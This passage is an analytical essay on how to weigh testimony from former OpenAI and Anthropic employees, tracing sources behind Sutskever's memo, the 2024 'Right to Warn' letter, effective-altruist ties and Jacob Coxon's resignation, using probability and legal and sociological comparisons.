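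Aviezer Tucker restated this reasoning in terms of probability in *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004). He says historians compare how probable the similarities between several pieces of evidence would be with a common cause and with separate causes. Suppose the probability that a former employee would, on her own, call the company's safety review "a fig leaf" is 0.01. The probability that two who had never been in touch would both use the phrase is then 0.0001. If the second had read the first, and would repeat the phrase half the time, the probability is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is fifty times as high. A reader who had thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the second had read the first should raise it to about 96 per cent after seeing both use the phrase.

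The historian then has to work out the common cause. Two people might share a phrase because a manager used it at a meeting they both attended, and both would still be witnesses to that meeting. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman in November 2023, testified that "a phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior'", according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever's memo to the directors alleged a "consistent pattern of lying". He had told them his view before he sent the memo, so the shared word "pattern" is unsurprising. It is evidence that they talked, but whether Toner also had her own grounds for distrusting Altman depends on what she saw.

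### Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots

Sutskever sent the 52-page memo to three independent directors, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. He named many executives in it, so a director skimming it could easily have thought that many people were complaining. According to Republic World, Sutskever testified at the 2026 trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, which also suggests a wide search.

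His earlier deposition, on 1 October 2025, gives a different impression. He said the directors asked him for the memo after discussing Altman with him, and that one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Most or all of the screenshots he used came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer then went through individual items and asked how he knew about them.

| Item in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Who else could have confirmed it |
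|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the safety board | Murati, with screenshots | Kwon; Sutskever did not ask him |
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive | Lightcap; Sutskever did not ask him |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Murati | Brockman; Sutskever did not ask him |
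| Altman set Daniela Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, against Murati | Murati | Amodei; the lawyer did not ask whether he had checked |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him feedback | Murati's screenshots | Diane Yoon, who attended meetings between them; Sutskever did not ask her |
| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever himself, at least for what Altman told him | Pachocki, for what Altman told him |

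Murati was Sutskever's source for five of these six items, one of which she got from Lightcap. Sutskever observed the sixth himself. He had suggested that the directors speak to two other colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. When the lawyer asked why he had not approached the people named in the memo, he said it had not occurred to him. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

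The item about the safety board shows the problem with this reliance. Sutskever said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. At the time, he had thought he knew. He said he had since learned no facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". A record of this claim would list nothing that he saw himself.

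Some of the material Murati supplied does not depend on her word. A screenshot of a text from Altman to Brockman is evidence of what Altman wrote, whoever passes it on. But Murati chose which messages Sutskever saw, and she may have left out others that would have made these look more innocent. Her summary of what Lightcap said about Y Combinator is much weaker evidence, because a reader has to trust both her memory and his knowledge.

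Sutskever had some reason to play down his old case against Altman when he testified, because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But his admissions about his sources concern particular people whom OpenAI or Musk could call to contradict him, and he did not withdraw the accusations.

Murati's own testimony later restored much of the credibility that the safety-board claim had lost, although it added no new witness to the conversation. She testified under oath, from her own memory, and described the check with Kwon that Sutskever had left out. She told the court that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", and Khaleej Times reported that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. That makes it less likely that she slanted her material to get him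 dismissed, though Republic World reported that Sutskever had discussed removing Altman with her.

### One incident or a habit

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) noted that Musk's lawyers cited Murati, Sutskever and Toner together against Altman's credibility during the trial. How many witnesses the three count as depends on the claim. On whether Altman misled Murati about the safety board, they count as one witness. Toner was not part of Altman's conversation with Murati, and she testified that one starting point for Altman's removal was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns.

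There are more independent witnesses if the claim is that Altman habitually told people inconsistent or untrue things. Murati and Sutskever describe separate incidents, each from their own experience. Langlois and Seignobos held that accounts of different events do not corroborate one another on those events, but that several imperfectly proved acts by the same man can together establish a habit. Toner also said that Altman resisted the board's oversight, which she was well placed to see as a director. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board. A reader may discount her testimony because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but Murati was not her source for what the board said.

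Dario Amodei may be another observer. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) mentions memos compiled by him as well as by Sutskever. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, so what he wrote while at OpenAI could not have drawn on Murati's material for the 2023 memo. But he has an obvious motive to criticize OpenAI. He now leads its main rival, and he had been in a power struggle there. By Sutskever's account, he wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

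Over several years, any chief executive will tell some colleagues conflicting things, and people who already distrust him will remember those occasions and forget the rest. A claim that he does this habitually therefore needs a comparison with how often an ordinary executive does it, which nobody in this dispute has supplied.

### What public information can show

According to Gazetteer SF, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, said on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that nobody needs OpenAI's internal secrets to understand the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI systems that are generally smarter than humans). He said publicly available information makes those dangers evident. His remark affects how a reader should treat many insiders.

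If he is right, working at OpenAI gave him no essential private evidence about those dangers. The same is true of colleagues who reached the conclusion in the same way. If ten of them agree that such systems could be catastrophic, all ten are interpreting much the same published research. Their training may make them better at this than most outsiders, and their agreement deserves weight as expert opinion about the future, but it adds no observation of how OpenAI behaves. The remark also helps the critics, because an outsider can examine the argument without having to trust them.

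Kokotajlo was talking about the technology, but some of his other claims depend on his having worked at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, reprinted a statement Kokotajlo posted on 4 June 2024, which mixes first-hand testimony, inference and opinion. He is a first-hand witness to his own refusal to sign the exit paperwork, and there are documents. He also wrote that people started resigning when they realised the company would not invest much more in safety research. He could see colleagues leave, but he had to rely on what they told him or on his own inference for their reasons. When he called it "foolish" to put so few resources into preparing, he was giving an opinion.

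thezvi also quoted a New York Times report of a conversation that Kokotajlo had with Altman in 2023. Kokotajlo urged him to "pivot to safety", and said that Altman claimed to agree but that nothing much changed. thezvi saw this as Altman's usual pattern of telling people what they want to hear. It is a first-hand observation that does not come through Murati, so it does bear on the alleged habit. It is weak evidence, however, because chief executives of all kinds agree politely with employees and then do nothing. His second-hand report of the disputed Bing test in India belongs in a separate record.

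### Interviews, podcasts and compilations

Kokotajlo appeared in a newspaper, a podcast and a thread within one week in June 2024. Langlois and Seignobos required special reasons to treat a second statement by the same author as a new observation. By that rule, his interviews count once for each thing he saw. Gizmodo quotes his LessWrong page, where he says he quit because he lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. The June 2024 statement gives the same reason at greater length, so the two count as one account.

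A later interview can still contain something new. Rodriguez, a podcast host, introduced one such interview by saying that security experts at major AI labs tell Kokotajlo the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those labs. That claim needs its own record, with nothing in the first-hand column and an unknown number of unnamed experts in the next.

Headline figures should also be traced to their source. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, August 2024) reported that nearly half of the staff who once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left the company within several months. The figure came from Kokotajlo, so a later article that repeats it still relies on him. Because the departures are separate events, anyone with a list of the team could also check them one by one.

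Compilations help readers find accounts but can lead them to count the same account more than once. According to Fortune (2025), two nonprofit watchdogs assembled "The OpenAI Files", a report on the company's leadership and safety culture, from legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts. If a former employee's complaint appears in a court filing, a news story about the filing and then the compilation, it still counts as one complaint.

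Podcasts can also contain first-hand evidence that a joint letter leaves out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in 2024, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he had received a formal warning for sharing a memo about weak security with the board. He said the company later told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI's main official reason for firing him was that he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner is a direct witness to what the company told him, and the first warning should exist in writing. According to thezvi's summary, he also said that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed that his outside conversations were normal at OpenAI. Until some of those colleagues say so themselves, they don't count as additional witnesses.

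### Where tracing fails

Readers know only where the six anonymous signers of the 2024 letter had worked and whether they were still employed there. Signing the letter doesn't show that someone had seen something alarming. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who signed under his own name, said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed because he thought staff at every lab should have the right to speak. Some of the anonymous signers may have had the same reason, though others may have had a great deal to tell.

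Confidentiality agreements cause a similar problem with people whose names are known. Kokotajlo said on *Hard Fork* that it was "tricky" to give details because OpenAI's agreements still bound him. The lawyer Lawrence Lessig, who by then represented 15 former employees, told Gazetteer SF that he thought Kokotajlo was free to talk, but that his clients still worried about liability. Platformer suggested that such restrictions might explain why the charges felt so thin. They might, but someone with damaging evidence and someone with only a general unease could both truthfully say that a contract keeps them from giving details. Some people with nothing to report will say so, as Nanda did, so vagueness is very slight evidence that a speaker has something to report, but it cannot replace an account of what the speaker saw.

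News reports based on unnamed people are even harder to trace, because readers may count the same person more than once under different descriptions. According to Hendrix, who interviewed Karen Hao about it, the account of the turmoil at OpenAI that Hao and Charlie Warzel published in The Atlantic in November 2023 drew on interviews with ten current and former employees. The six anonymous signers came forward seven months later. The two groups together could include anywhere from ten to sixteen people. Reporters who promise to protect their sources cannot compare lists to find out, but they can still tell readers how many of their sources were present at each event and how many had only heard about it.

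## Weighing shared effective-altruist and rationalist ties

Two former employees can see different events, never discuss them, and still make the same mistake because they learned to think about AI in the same community. Asking who told whom will not reveal this shared influence. People usually have this influence in mind when they dismiss a critic as an effective altruist or a rationalist. The objection matters only if the critic really has ties to the community and those ties could have changed what the critic said about the company.

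### Which ties are on record

Neither movement keeps a full membership list, so readers have to rely on what people say about themselves and on records of their jobs and funding. In *INVESTIGATION*, an article for the student-run Stanford Review, Wang (2026) alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. Part of Wang's case concerns Page Hedley and Steven Adler, two former OpenAI employees who lead Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that supported the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development.

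Hedley's tie is well documented. He has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors sympathetic to the movement. Wang's evidence about Adler is much thinner and does not document a tie. It consists of a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls a "fellow effective altruist", and a donation to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic funds. People take jobs with founders whose philosophy they don't share, and the donation is evidence of Adler's politics.

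Several better-known critics have past jobs that connect them to these circles. Kokotajlo worked for an AI safety organisation before he joined OpenAI. Jan Leike and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre funded partly by effective-altruist donors, though Leike was there for only six months. Mira Murati came to OpenAI from Tesla and the sensor company Leap Motion, and Ilya Sutskever came from Google. Neither is known to have worked for, or received a grant from, an organisation in either movement. Nobody can classify the six anonymous signers of 2024.

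Fear of AI is a poor sign of membership where other evidence is missing, because too many people outside the movement share it. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. If 1 researcher in 20 belongs to the movement, and every member and half of the others put the risk at 5 per cent or more, a researcher who gives such an estimate has only about a 10 per cent chance of being a member.

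The companies also have ties to effective altruism. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a key figure in the movement's early days, though he now denies any link. Two of the largest donors to AI safety work, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, have invested in Anthropic. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies. If so, a tie to effective altruism could bias a witness towards Anthropic as easily as against it.

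### How a shared movement could produce agreement

Before any lab hired them, some critics already believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Someone with that belief needs less evidence than a sceptic to call a company reckless, so the belief makes their judgements more likely to be wrong. It has much less effect on reports of plain fact, such as the date of a test. The best evidence of the beliefs people brought with them is what they wrote before they took the job. Kokotajlo brought his interest in the risk with him but changed his mind about the timing afterwards. According to NZ Herald, he had predicted in his previous job that AI might reach human-level generality in 2050, but by June 2024 he gave a 50 per cent chance that it would happen by 2027.

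Hiring for safety jobs can lead critics to agree without any of them being mistaken. Labs recruit safety staff from among people who worry about safety, and effective altruists have worried about AI for longer than most. Those staff run the tests, attend the reviews and ask for computing power, so they are the most likely to see a safety failure. When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, which an employee in sales with no ties to any movement could not have reported.

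An honest process may produce a group of witnesses with similar backgrounds. Suppose that 60 per cent of a lab's safety team has ties to effective altruism, against 5 per cent of its other staff, and that five people report a skipped test, four of whom have ties. The chance that at least four of five randomly chosen people would have ties is about one in three for the safety team and one in 33,000 for the other staff. The witnesses' accounts should therefore be compared with those of colleagues in the same posts who have no ties. If these colleagues tell the same story, the posts explain the agreement, but the movement becomes a better explanation if they deny it.

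Members of a movement may also interpret ambiguous events in the same way. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's safety procedures, including its joint review board with Microsoft, rarely seemed to slow anything down. That could mean that the reviews were ineffective, or that the products had few serious problems to find. Ten people who already expected ineffective reviews would probably all choose the first interpretation, so nine of their accounts would add little to the first. To test for this, a reader can ask each witness to describe only what happened, then show the description to someone with different expectations. Testimony from a member of the movement who saw the same events and thought the company had behaved well would be especially useful.

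Critics of the movement tend to overlook one effect of a suspicious reading. Suppose we ask two employees whether their company is careless. The worried one would say yes with probability 0.9 if it is careless and 0.45 if it is not. Her more relaxed colleague would say yes with probability 0.6 if it is careless and 0.15 if it is not.

| Answer | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the company is careless, from even odds |
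|---|---|---|
| Worried employee says yes | 2 | 67% |
| Relaxed employee says yes | 4 | 80% |
| Worried employee says no | 0.18 | 15% |
| Relaxed employee says no | 0.47 | 32% |

An accusation from an employee who worries about AI risk is weaker evidence than the same accusation from a less worried colleague, but her assurance that a lab is safe is stronger evidence than the colleague's. Anyone who discounts a critic's accusations as alarmism therefore has to give extra weight to that critic's concessions.

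Rewards after leaving come closest to a motive for lying. A former employee who relies on one circle for friends, grants and the next job has reason to say what that circle likes to hear. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, and Hedley and Adler run a body that promotes AI standards. All three would find their work harder to justify if the labs were plainly careful. But people who are sincerely alarmed also look for work on what alarms them, so the new job alone is weak evidence of dishonesty. A job offer made before the public statement would be stronger evidence, as would an account that grew harsher once the salary began. Kokotajlo's account did not change in that way. In an email to his team in April 2024, he already gave the reason he has cited ever since, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI.

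### Shared membership in court

American courts have a settled way to handle this kind of evidence. In *United States v. Abel* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a bank robbery case. One of the robbers, Kurt Ehle, had pleaded guilty and testified that John Abel took part. Abel called Robert Mills, who had known both men in prison. Mills testified that Ehle had told him of a plan to accuse Abel falsely in return for better treatment. The prosecutor then recalled Ehle, who testified that all three men belonged to a secret prison organisation whose members had to deny its existence and lie, steal and kill for one another. The organisation was the Aryan Brotherhood, but the trial judge kept the name from the jury.

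An appeal court threw out the conviction, objecting that the prosecutor had invited the jury to conclude that Mills must be lying because of the group he belonged to, without proof that he had accepted its rules. The Supreme Court unanimously reinstated the conviction. Justice Rehnquist wrote that common membership of an organisation, even without proof that the witness had adopted its tenets, was "certainly probative of bias". He defined bias as any relationship that might lead a witness to slant his testimony, "unconsciously or otherwise". The jury still heard Mills's evidence and had to decide how much less weight to give it because of his membership.

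Rehnquist also explained why some memberships matter more than others. The gang's rules about perjury bore directly on how strong Mills's bias was likely to be. If both men had instead belonged to a loosely knit group unconnected with the case, such as the Book of the Month Club, the inference of bias might have been small or non-existent.

Shared membership in effective altruism is stronger evidence of bias than shared membership in a book club, but weaker than shared membership in a gang. The movement has no oath and no rule that members must lie for each other, but AI risk, the subject of the testimony, is one of its main concerns. Its opponents add that people who judge acts by their consequences may excuse a useful lie, and they cite Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive and major donor to the movement whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. But anyone who sincerely expects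 AI to kill everybody has a reason to exaggerate, whether or not he is a member. Once a witness has stated that belief openly, as most of these critics have, his membership adds little evidence about his motives. It is still evidence of whom he talks to and who might employ him.

*Abel* also concerned a bond between a witness, Mills, and the defendant he was trying to help, whereas the former employees' bond is mainly with each other. The closest parallel to Mills would be an effective altruist who testified in favour of Anthropic, given the movement's links to the company. One who criticises Anthropic is speaking against some of his own connections.

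### People who leave religious movements

Sociologists of religion have argued for decades about how far to trust people who leave a group and then denounce it. In *The Politics of Religious Apostasy* (1998), David Bromley distinguished three kinds of leaver. Defectors negotiate their exit with the organisation and leave quietly. Whistleblowers take a complaint to an outside authority. Apostates, in Bromley's narrow sense, join a coalition that opposes the group and tell a story of capture and escape. The coalition needs these stories, helps apostates tell them and gives them new standing as experts on the evil they escaped.

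For *Leaving Cults* (1987), Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had chosen to leave the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement or the Children of God. Two-thirds said they felt wiser for the experience, and fewer than one in ten felt duped or brainwashed. James Lewis surveyed 154 former members of such groups in 1986 and found that those with more contact with the anti-cult movement viewed their time inside more negatively. The former members the public hears from are therefore a poor sample of all those who leave.

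Bryan Wilson, an Oxford sociologist, argued in a 1994 essay that neither a researcher nor a court could readily treat an apostate as a reliable source. He thought that apostates need to justify both joining and leaving, and that they rehearse their stories until the group appears as a villain. The Church of Scientology, which had an obvious interest in this conclusion, published the essay.

Other scholars thought this went much too far. Benjamin Zablocki found that people who had left a religious community gave accounts about as reliable as those of people who stayed. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi pointed out in 2001 that when new religious movements ended in disaster, hostile outsiders and detractors had usually been closer to the truth than sympathetic academics. Deborah Layton, who escaped from the Peoples Temple settlement at Jonestown, swore an affidavit in June 1978 about rehearsals for mass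 suicide there. More than 900 people died that November. Lewis's correlation may also arise either because opposing groups teach leavers to remember the worst or because the people a group treated worst seek out its opponents.

A reader can tell the two apart only by comparing what a leaver said before he met the opposition with what he said afterwards. That test also applies to former employees, as does the warning that the loudest leavers are unusual, but much of the rest of the comparison with apostates doesn't. An apostate gives up his old beliefs, whereas many former lab employees say they kept theirs and the company failed to live up to them, which makes them more like reformers. People also change employers routinely, and they don't need to say they had been captured to explain why they left. Companies have contracts, logs and test reports that can confirm or refute a leaver's claims,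 but they can also threaten his savings, whereas Wright's quiet leavers had no shares to lose by talking to him.

### Coxon's career and what he claimed

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic raised all of these questions. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to Nolan, he said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. He also said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

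The fullest account of Coxon's background comes from a Wall Street Journal profile, which *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) summarises. At school he read *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI could threaten human existence. He won a silver and a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied mathematics at Cambridge and then joined London's rationalist community, living at Newspeak House, a shared house and events venue. He has said that he identifies with rationalist thinking but rejects some practices associated with the community.

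He traded commodities for a while, then joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency. He worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, so he was making models more capable rather than testing their safety. He noticed when members of OpenAI's safety team began to leave, but he was not alarmed. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026, partly because it seemed more open about the risks.

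After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reported similar incidents. In late August, METR's findings made the Hugging Face episode look worse than people had thought. Coxon took his concerns to his managers and briefly considered safety work, but decided that even this would make him "complicit in the race". He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so none of his shares had vested.

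### The case that he was a movement man

Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, disputed the popular account that Coxon was a programmer who became frightened after looking hard at his own work. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and thinks that fears of extinction are misguided. He argued that Coxon had belonged to the effective-altruism movement before he ever worked at a lab, joined to change the companies from inside and chose when to leave. He called Coxon technically "the real thing" and said his fears seemed heartfelt, so Goertzel's complaint is about how Coxon presented himself.

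He gave three main pieces of evidence. Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, which had reportedly taken money from effective-altruist funds. According to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies nonprofit funding, Coxon received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship programme of the Good Ventures Foundation, which belongs to Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. 80,000 Hours, an effective-altruist careers organisation, has long advised talented young people to take jobs at AI labs.

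The funding of Newspeak House is very weak evidence about one of its residents. The scholarship would be a documented tie to effective altruism, but Goertzel conceded that the exact figure was "online gossip" because the records naming recipients no longer seemed to be public. American private foundations have to list their grants in annual tax returns, so the return for the right year should show whether the figure is correct. Even if it is, a modest award the year before Coxon entered the industry gives him no continuing financial interest in what he says now.

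The careers advice is harder to assess. If Coxon joined Anthropic because he trusted it, his later criticism is a change of mind, and people seldom change their minds without a reason. If he joined to influence it, he may have expected to find fault. His three years of pretraining work fit both explanations. So does his departure before vesting, since he might have sincerely objected to staying, or seen that giving up the money would make him more credible. His lack of alarm when OpenAI's safety staff left, for which he is the only source, counts somewhat against a long-standing plan.

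Two other arguments concern Coxon's network. David Sacks made his charge of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" ten months before Coxon resigned, so it is not evidence about Coxon specifically. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, reports a more specific argument from the researcher Parker Thayer, who found that accounts warning of AI catastrophe had spread Coxon's post in its crucial first minutes. Thayer noted that funders of groups that issue such warnings, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, were also investors in Anthropic. He suspected a publicity operation to win support for Democrats' plans to regulate AI. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called the affair a "psy op".

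Almost any event fits a theory in which the same donors gain both when Anthropic prospers and when its critics succeed. The theory would have fitted just as well if Coxon had praised Anthropic. Thayer's supporters also have to explain why the donors would want someone to call Anthropic irresponsible shortly before it sold shares to the public, when they had invested in it themselves. They can answer that strict regulation would protect the leading companies from new competitors. That is possible, but Coxon's post is hardly more likely if their theory is true than if he simply meant what he wrote.

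Kokotajlo's contact with Coxon matters most for counting witnesses, but it has attracted less attention. The profile reported that Kokotajlo urged Coxon towards resigning during a walk on the Berkeley campus, and was among those who spread his post within minutes. Their agreement that the labs are behaving irresponsibly is therefore not fully independent. The degree of overlap depends on what Coxon thought before the walk, and the managers who heard his concerns could help to establish when he formed them. Joe Benton, who quit Anthropic's safety team in August, gave a similar warning. He and Coxon had been on the same British mathematics team as teenagers, a connection that a search for effective altruists would miss.

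### The publicity firm

Coxon said after his resignation that he was not working with any outside organisation. On 24 September the technology news site Pirate Wires reported otherwise. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026) is a repost of the story's published summary on the forum Free Republic. Unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that DEY., a publicity firm that represents many prominent AI-safety figures, was booking Coxon's interviews. One source said the firm had also booked Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and campaigns against building superintelligence, for interviews coinciding with Coxon's announcement. The summary includes Coxon's earlier denial but no response from him to the sources' account.

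The two allegations differ in weight. Coxon posted to an account with fewer than a hundred followers, and Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, noted that he had a Wikipedia article by the next day. Someone in that position might well accept help with interview requests. If he engaged the firm after his denial, the denial was true when he made it, though he should then have corrected it. The booking of Soares would show that the firm knew in advance, but the report of it depends on one unnamed source. The booking could also mean only that somebody warned the firm, with or without Coxon's knowledge. Dated emails or a contract would settle both points.

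Even a proven lie about the firm would not affect all of his claims equally.

| Allegation | What it would weaken if true | What it would leave standing |
|---|---|---|
| He feared AI before he joined a lab | The story that inside knowledge alone converted him | His report that colleagues share the fear |
| Good Ventures paid him a scholarship in 2022 | Any impression that he came from outside the movement | The date on which he left Anthropic |
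| Kokotajlo urged him to resign | His verdict on the labs, as an addition to Kokotajlo's | His own observations of both workplaces |
| Allied accounts spread his post | The idea that its reach showed spontaneous public alarm | Everything in the post about the companies |
| A publicity firm booked interviews while he denied outside help | His candour, and claims that rest on his word alone, such as his view of OpenAI's staff | The vesting date, which Anthropic's records would show |
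| He intends to work in advocacy | His strongest language, such as "gambling with our lives" | Admissions that do not help his cause |

Goertzel is the source for the last of these. Coxon told TIME that he hoped to do work "in that vein," referring to Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. That hope could give him a reason to describe the labs as negatively as he honestly can.

The allegations do the least damage to his statement about what Anthropic's staff believe, because colleagues still at the company publicly confirmed it. His description of OpenAI's staff is more vulnerable to them because it is an impression of what other people have "internalized", it comes from someone who left for a rival, and no document could settle it.

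Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. If Goertzel is right about him, this admission is among his most valuable statements, because a committed campaigner with a publicity firm behind him had a strong motive to say the opposite. It is weaker evidence than the same statement from a safety reviewer would be, since he spent only four months at the company and worked on pretraining. A reader who discounts his accusations because of his ties should still count the admission in Anthropic's favour.

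## Examining joint letters and shared lawyers

People who sign a joint statement usually agree to somebody else's wording, and they often talk to one another before they sign. Their accounts could become more alike through collusion, where witnesses agree on what to say, or through contamination, where contact with other accounts changes a witness's own without any intent to deceive. Nobody has produced evidence that the labs' critics colluded. Contamination is harder to rule out, because it needs no plan and the witness may not notice it.

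### Who signed the "Right to Warn" letter

The thirteen signers of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave their employers as follows:

| Employer | Named | Anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 7 | 6 | 13 |

The OpenAI signers who gave their names had all left the company, Daniel Ziegler three years earlier, so they could describe it only as it was when they worked there. The only signer who gave both his name and a current employer was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had no complaint about that company.

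Press accounts of these numbers differ, and some are wrong. Gazetteer SF described all thirteen signers as former employees, but five still worked for the labs and were best placed to see what the companies were doing in June 2024. VentureBeat gave the right total for OpenAI but left Carroll Wainwright out of its list of names. A year later, SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI staff and AI experts ask Attorneys General to block for-profit* (2025) attributed a different letter to several of the 2024 signers, including the four anonymous OpenAI employees, although nobody signed that second letter anonymously. The article would lead readers to think the same group had spoken out twice, so it is safer to count the signatures on the document itself.

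### Assertions, opinions and demands

The letter is about AI companies in general. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are named only beside the signatures, and the signers did not accuse either company of skipping a test, releasing a dangerous model or misleading the public. They came closest when they complained that staff could raise concerns only with companies that "may be failing to address these issues".

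The signers made few factual assertions, and most concern law or contracts. They wrote that AI companies have weak duties to share information with governments and none with civil society, that whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, and that confidentiality agreements stop staff from speaking to outsiders. A lawyer who had the statutes and one of the contracts could check all of this without trusting any signer. The signers also claimed that companies have financial incentives to avoid oversight, which an outsider could infer too.

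The signers came closest to describing their own experience when they wrote that "some of us" reasonably fear retaliation. Someone without that fear could honestly sign that sentence, and Ziegler may have been such a person. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that he had not been afraid to speak out internally when he worked at OpenAI, and that he was less interested in scolding the company than in getting all the labs to be more open.

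The rest of the letter is opinion and four demands. The signers wanted companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover concerns about risk, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and an independent body, and tolerate open criticism. They also wanted protection for staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

A demand is neither true nor false, but the signatures are good evidence that thirteen people wanted these rules. Someone at a careful lab could want them as much as someone at a careless one, so a signature on this letter is very weak evidence that OpenAI neglected safety, with a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1. What Kokotajlo, Saunders or any other signer said separately may be much stronger evidence.

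### How the group formed

The fullest public chronology is *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is not a neutral source, because it supports employees who want to raise concerns and Kokotajlo has joined one of its campaigns. But readers can check most of the chronology's dates against public posts and articles.

Kokotajlo announced his resignation on LessWrong in April 2024 without mentioning OpenAI's exit agreement. On 11 May he confirmed in a comment there that he had refused to sign it. Vox published its investigation of the agreements on 17 May, and Lawrence Lessig then approached him and offered to represent him for free. Other people were already contacting Kokotajlo, and according to Gazetteer SF, he told them to get in touch with "a good lawyer" if they felt as he did. The letter came out on 4 June.

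Lessig had ten clients when he wrote about the case for CNN and fifteen about a week later. Only eleven of the letter's signers had worked at OpenAI, so at least four of his fifteen OpenAI clients had not signed it. He may not have represented every signer either, since *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024) described his clients as "some of those employees". Signing the letter and hiring Lessig were separate decisions, so a reader cannot infer one from the other.

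The letter's two known organisers, Kokotajlo and Ziegler, did not overlap at OpenAI. Ziegler left in 2021 and Kokotajlo arrived in 2022, so they must have come into contact some other way. Newsday reported that several signers, including Ziegler, had ties to effective altruism, and the two may have met that way. They also observed the company in different periods, so if both described the same habit from their own experience, their agreement could not come from misremembering the same meeting.

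AIWI concedes that little is publicly known about how the group came together. It is not known who wrote the first draft, who saw it, or whether anyone refused to sign.

Kokotajlo's referrals favoured people who agreed with him. This is selection rather than contamination, because someone who thought OpenAI careless before calling Lessig did not get that opinion from him. But selection does affect how strong the evidence from fifteen clients is. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreements. If 3 per cent of 500 leavers had independently formed a mistaken view of the company, there would be fifteen of them, and word of mouth would be a good way to find them.

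### Seven people who signed more than once

Lessig filed the court brief for twelve former employees on 11 April 2025. The open letter to the attorneys general, *Not for Private Gain* by Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025), followed twelve days later. The table shows who signed which document.

| Signers | "Right to Warn" | Court brief | *Not for Private Gain* | Years at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
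| Jacob Hilton | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2018–2023 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2022–2024 |
| William Saunders | Yes | Yes | No | About 2021–2024 |
| Carroll Wainwright | Yes | Yes | No | 2021–2024 |
| Steven Adler | Not by name | Yes | Yes | 2020–2024 |
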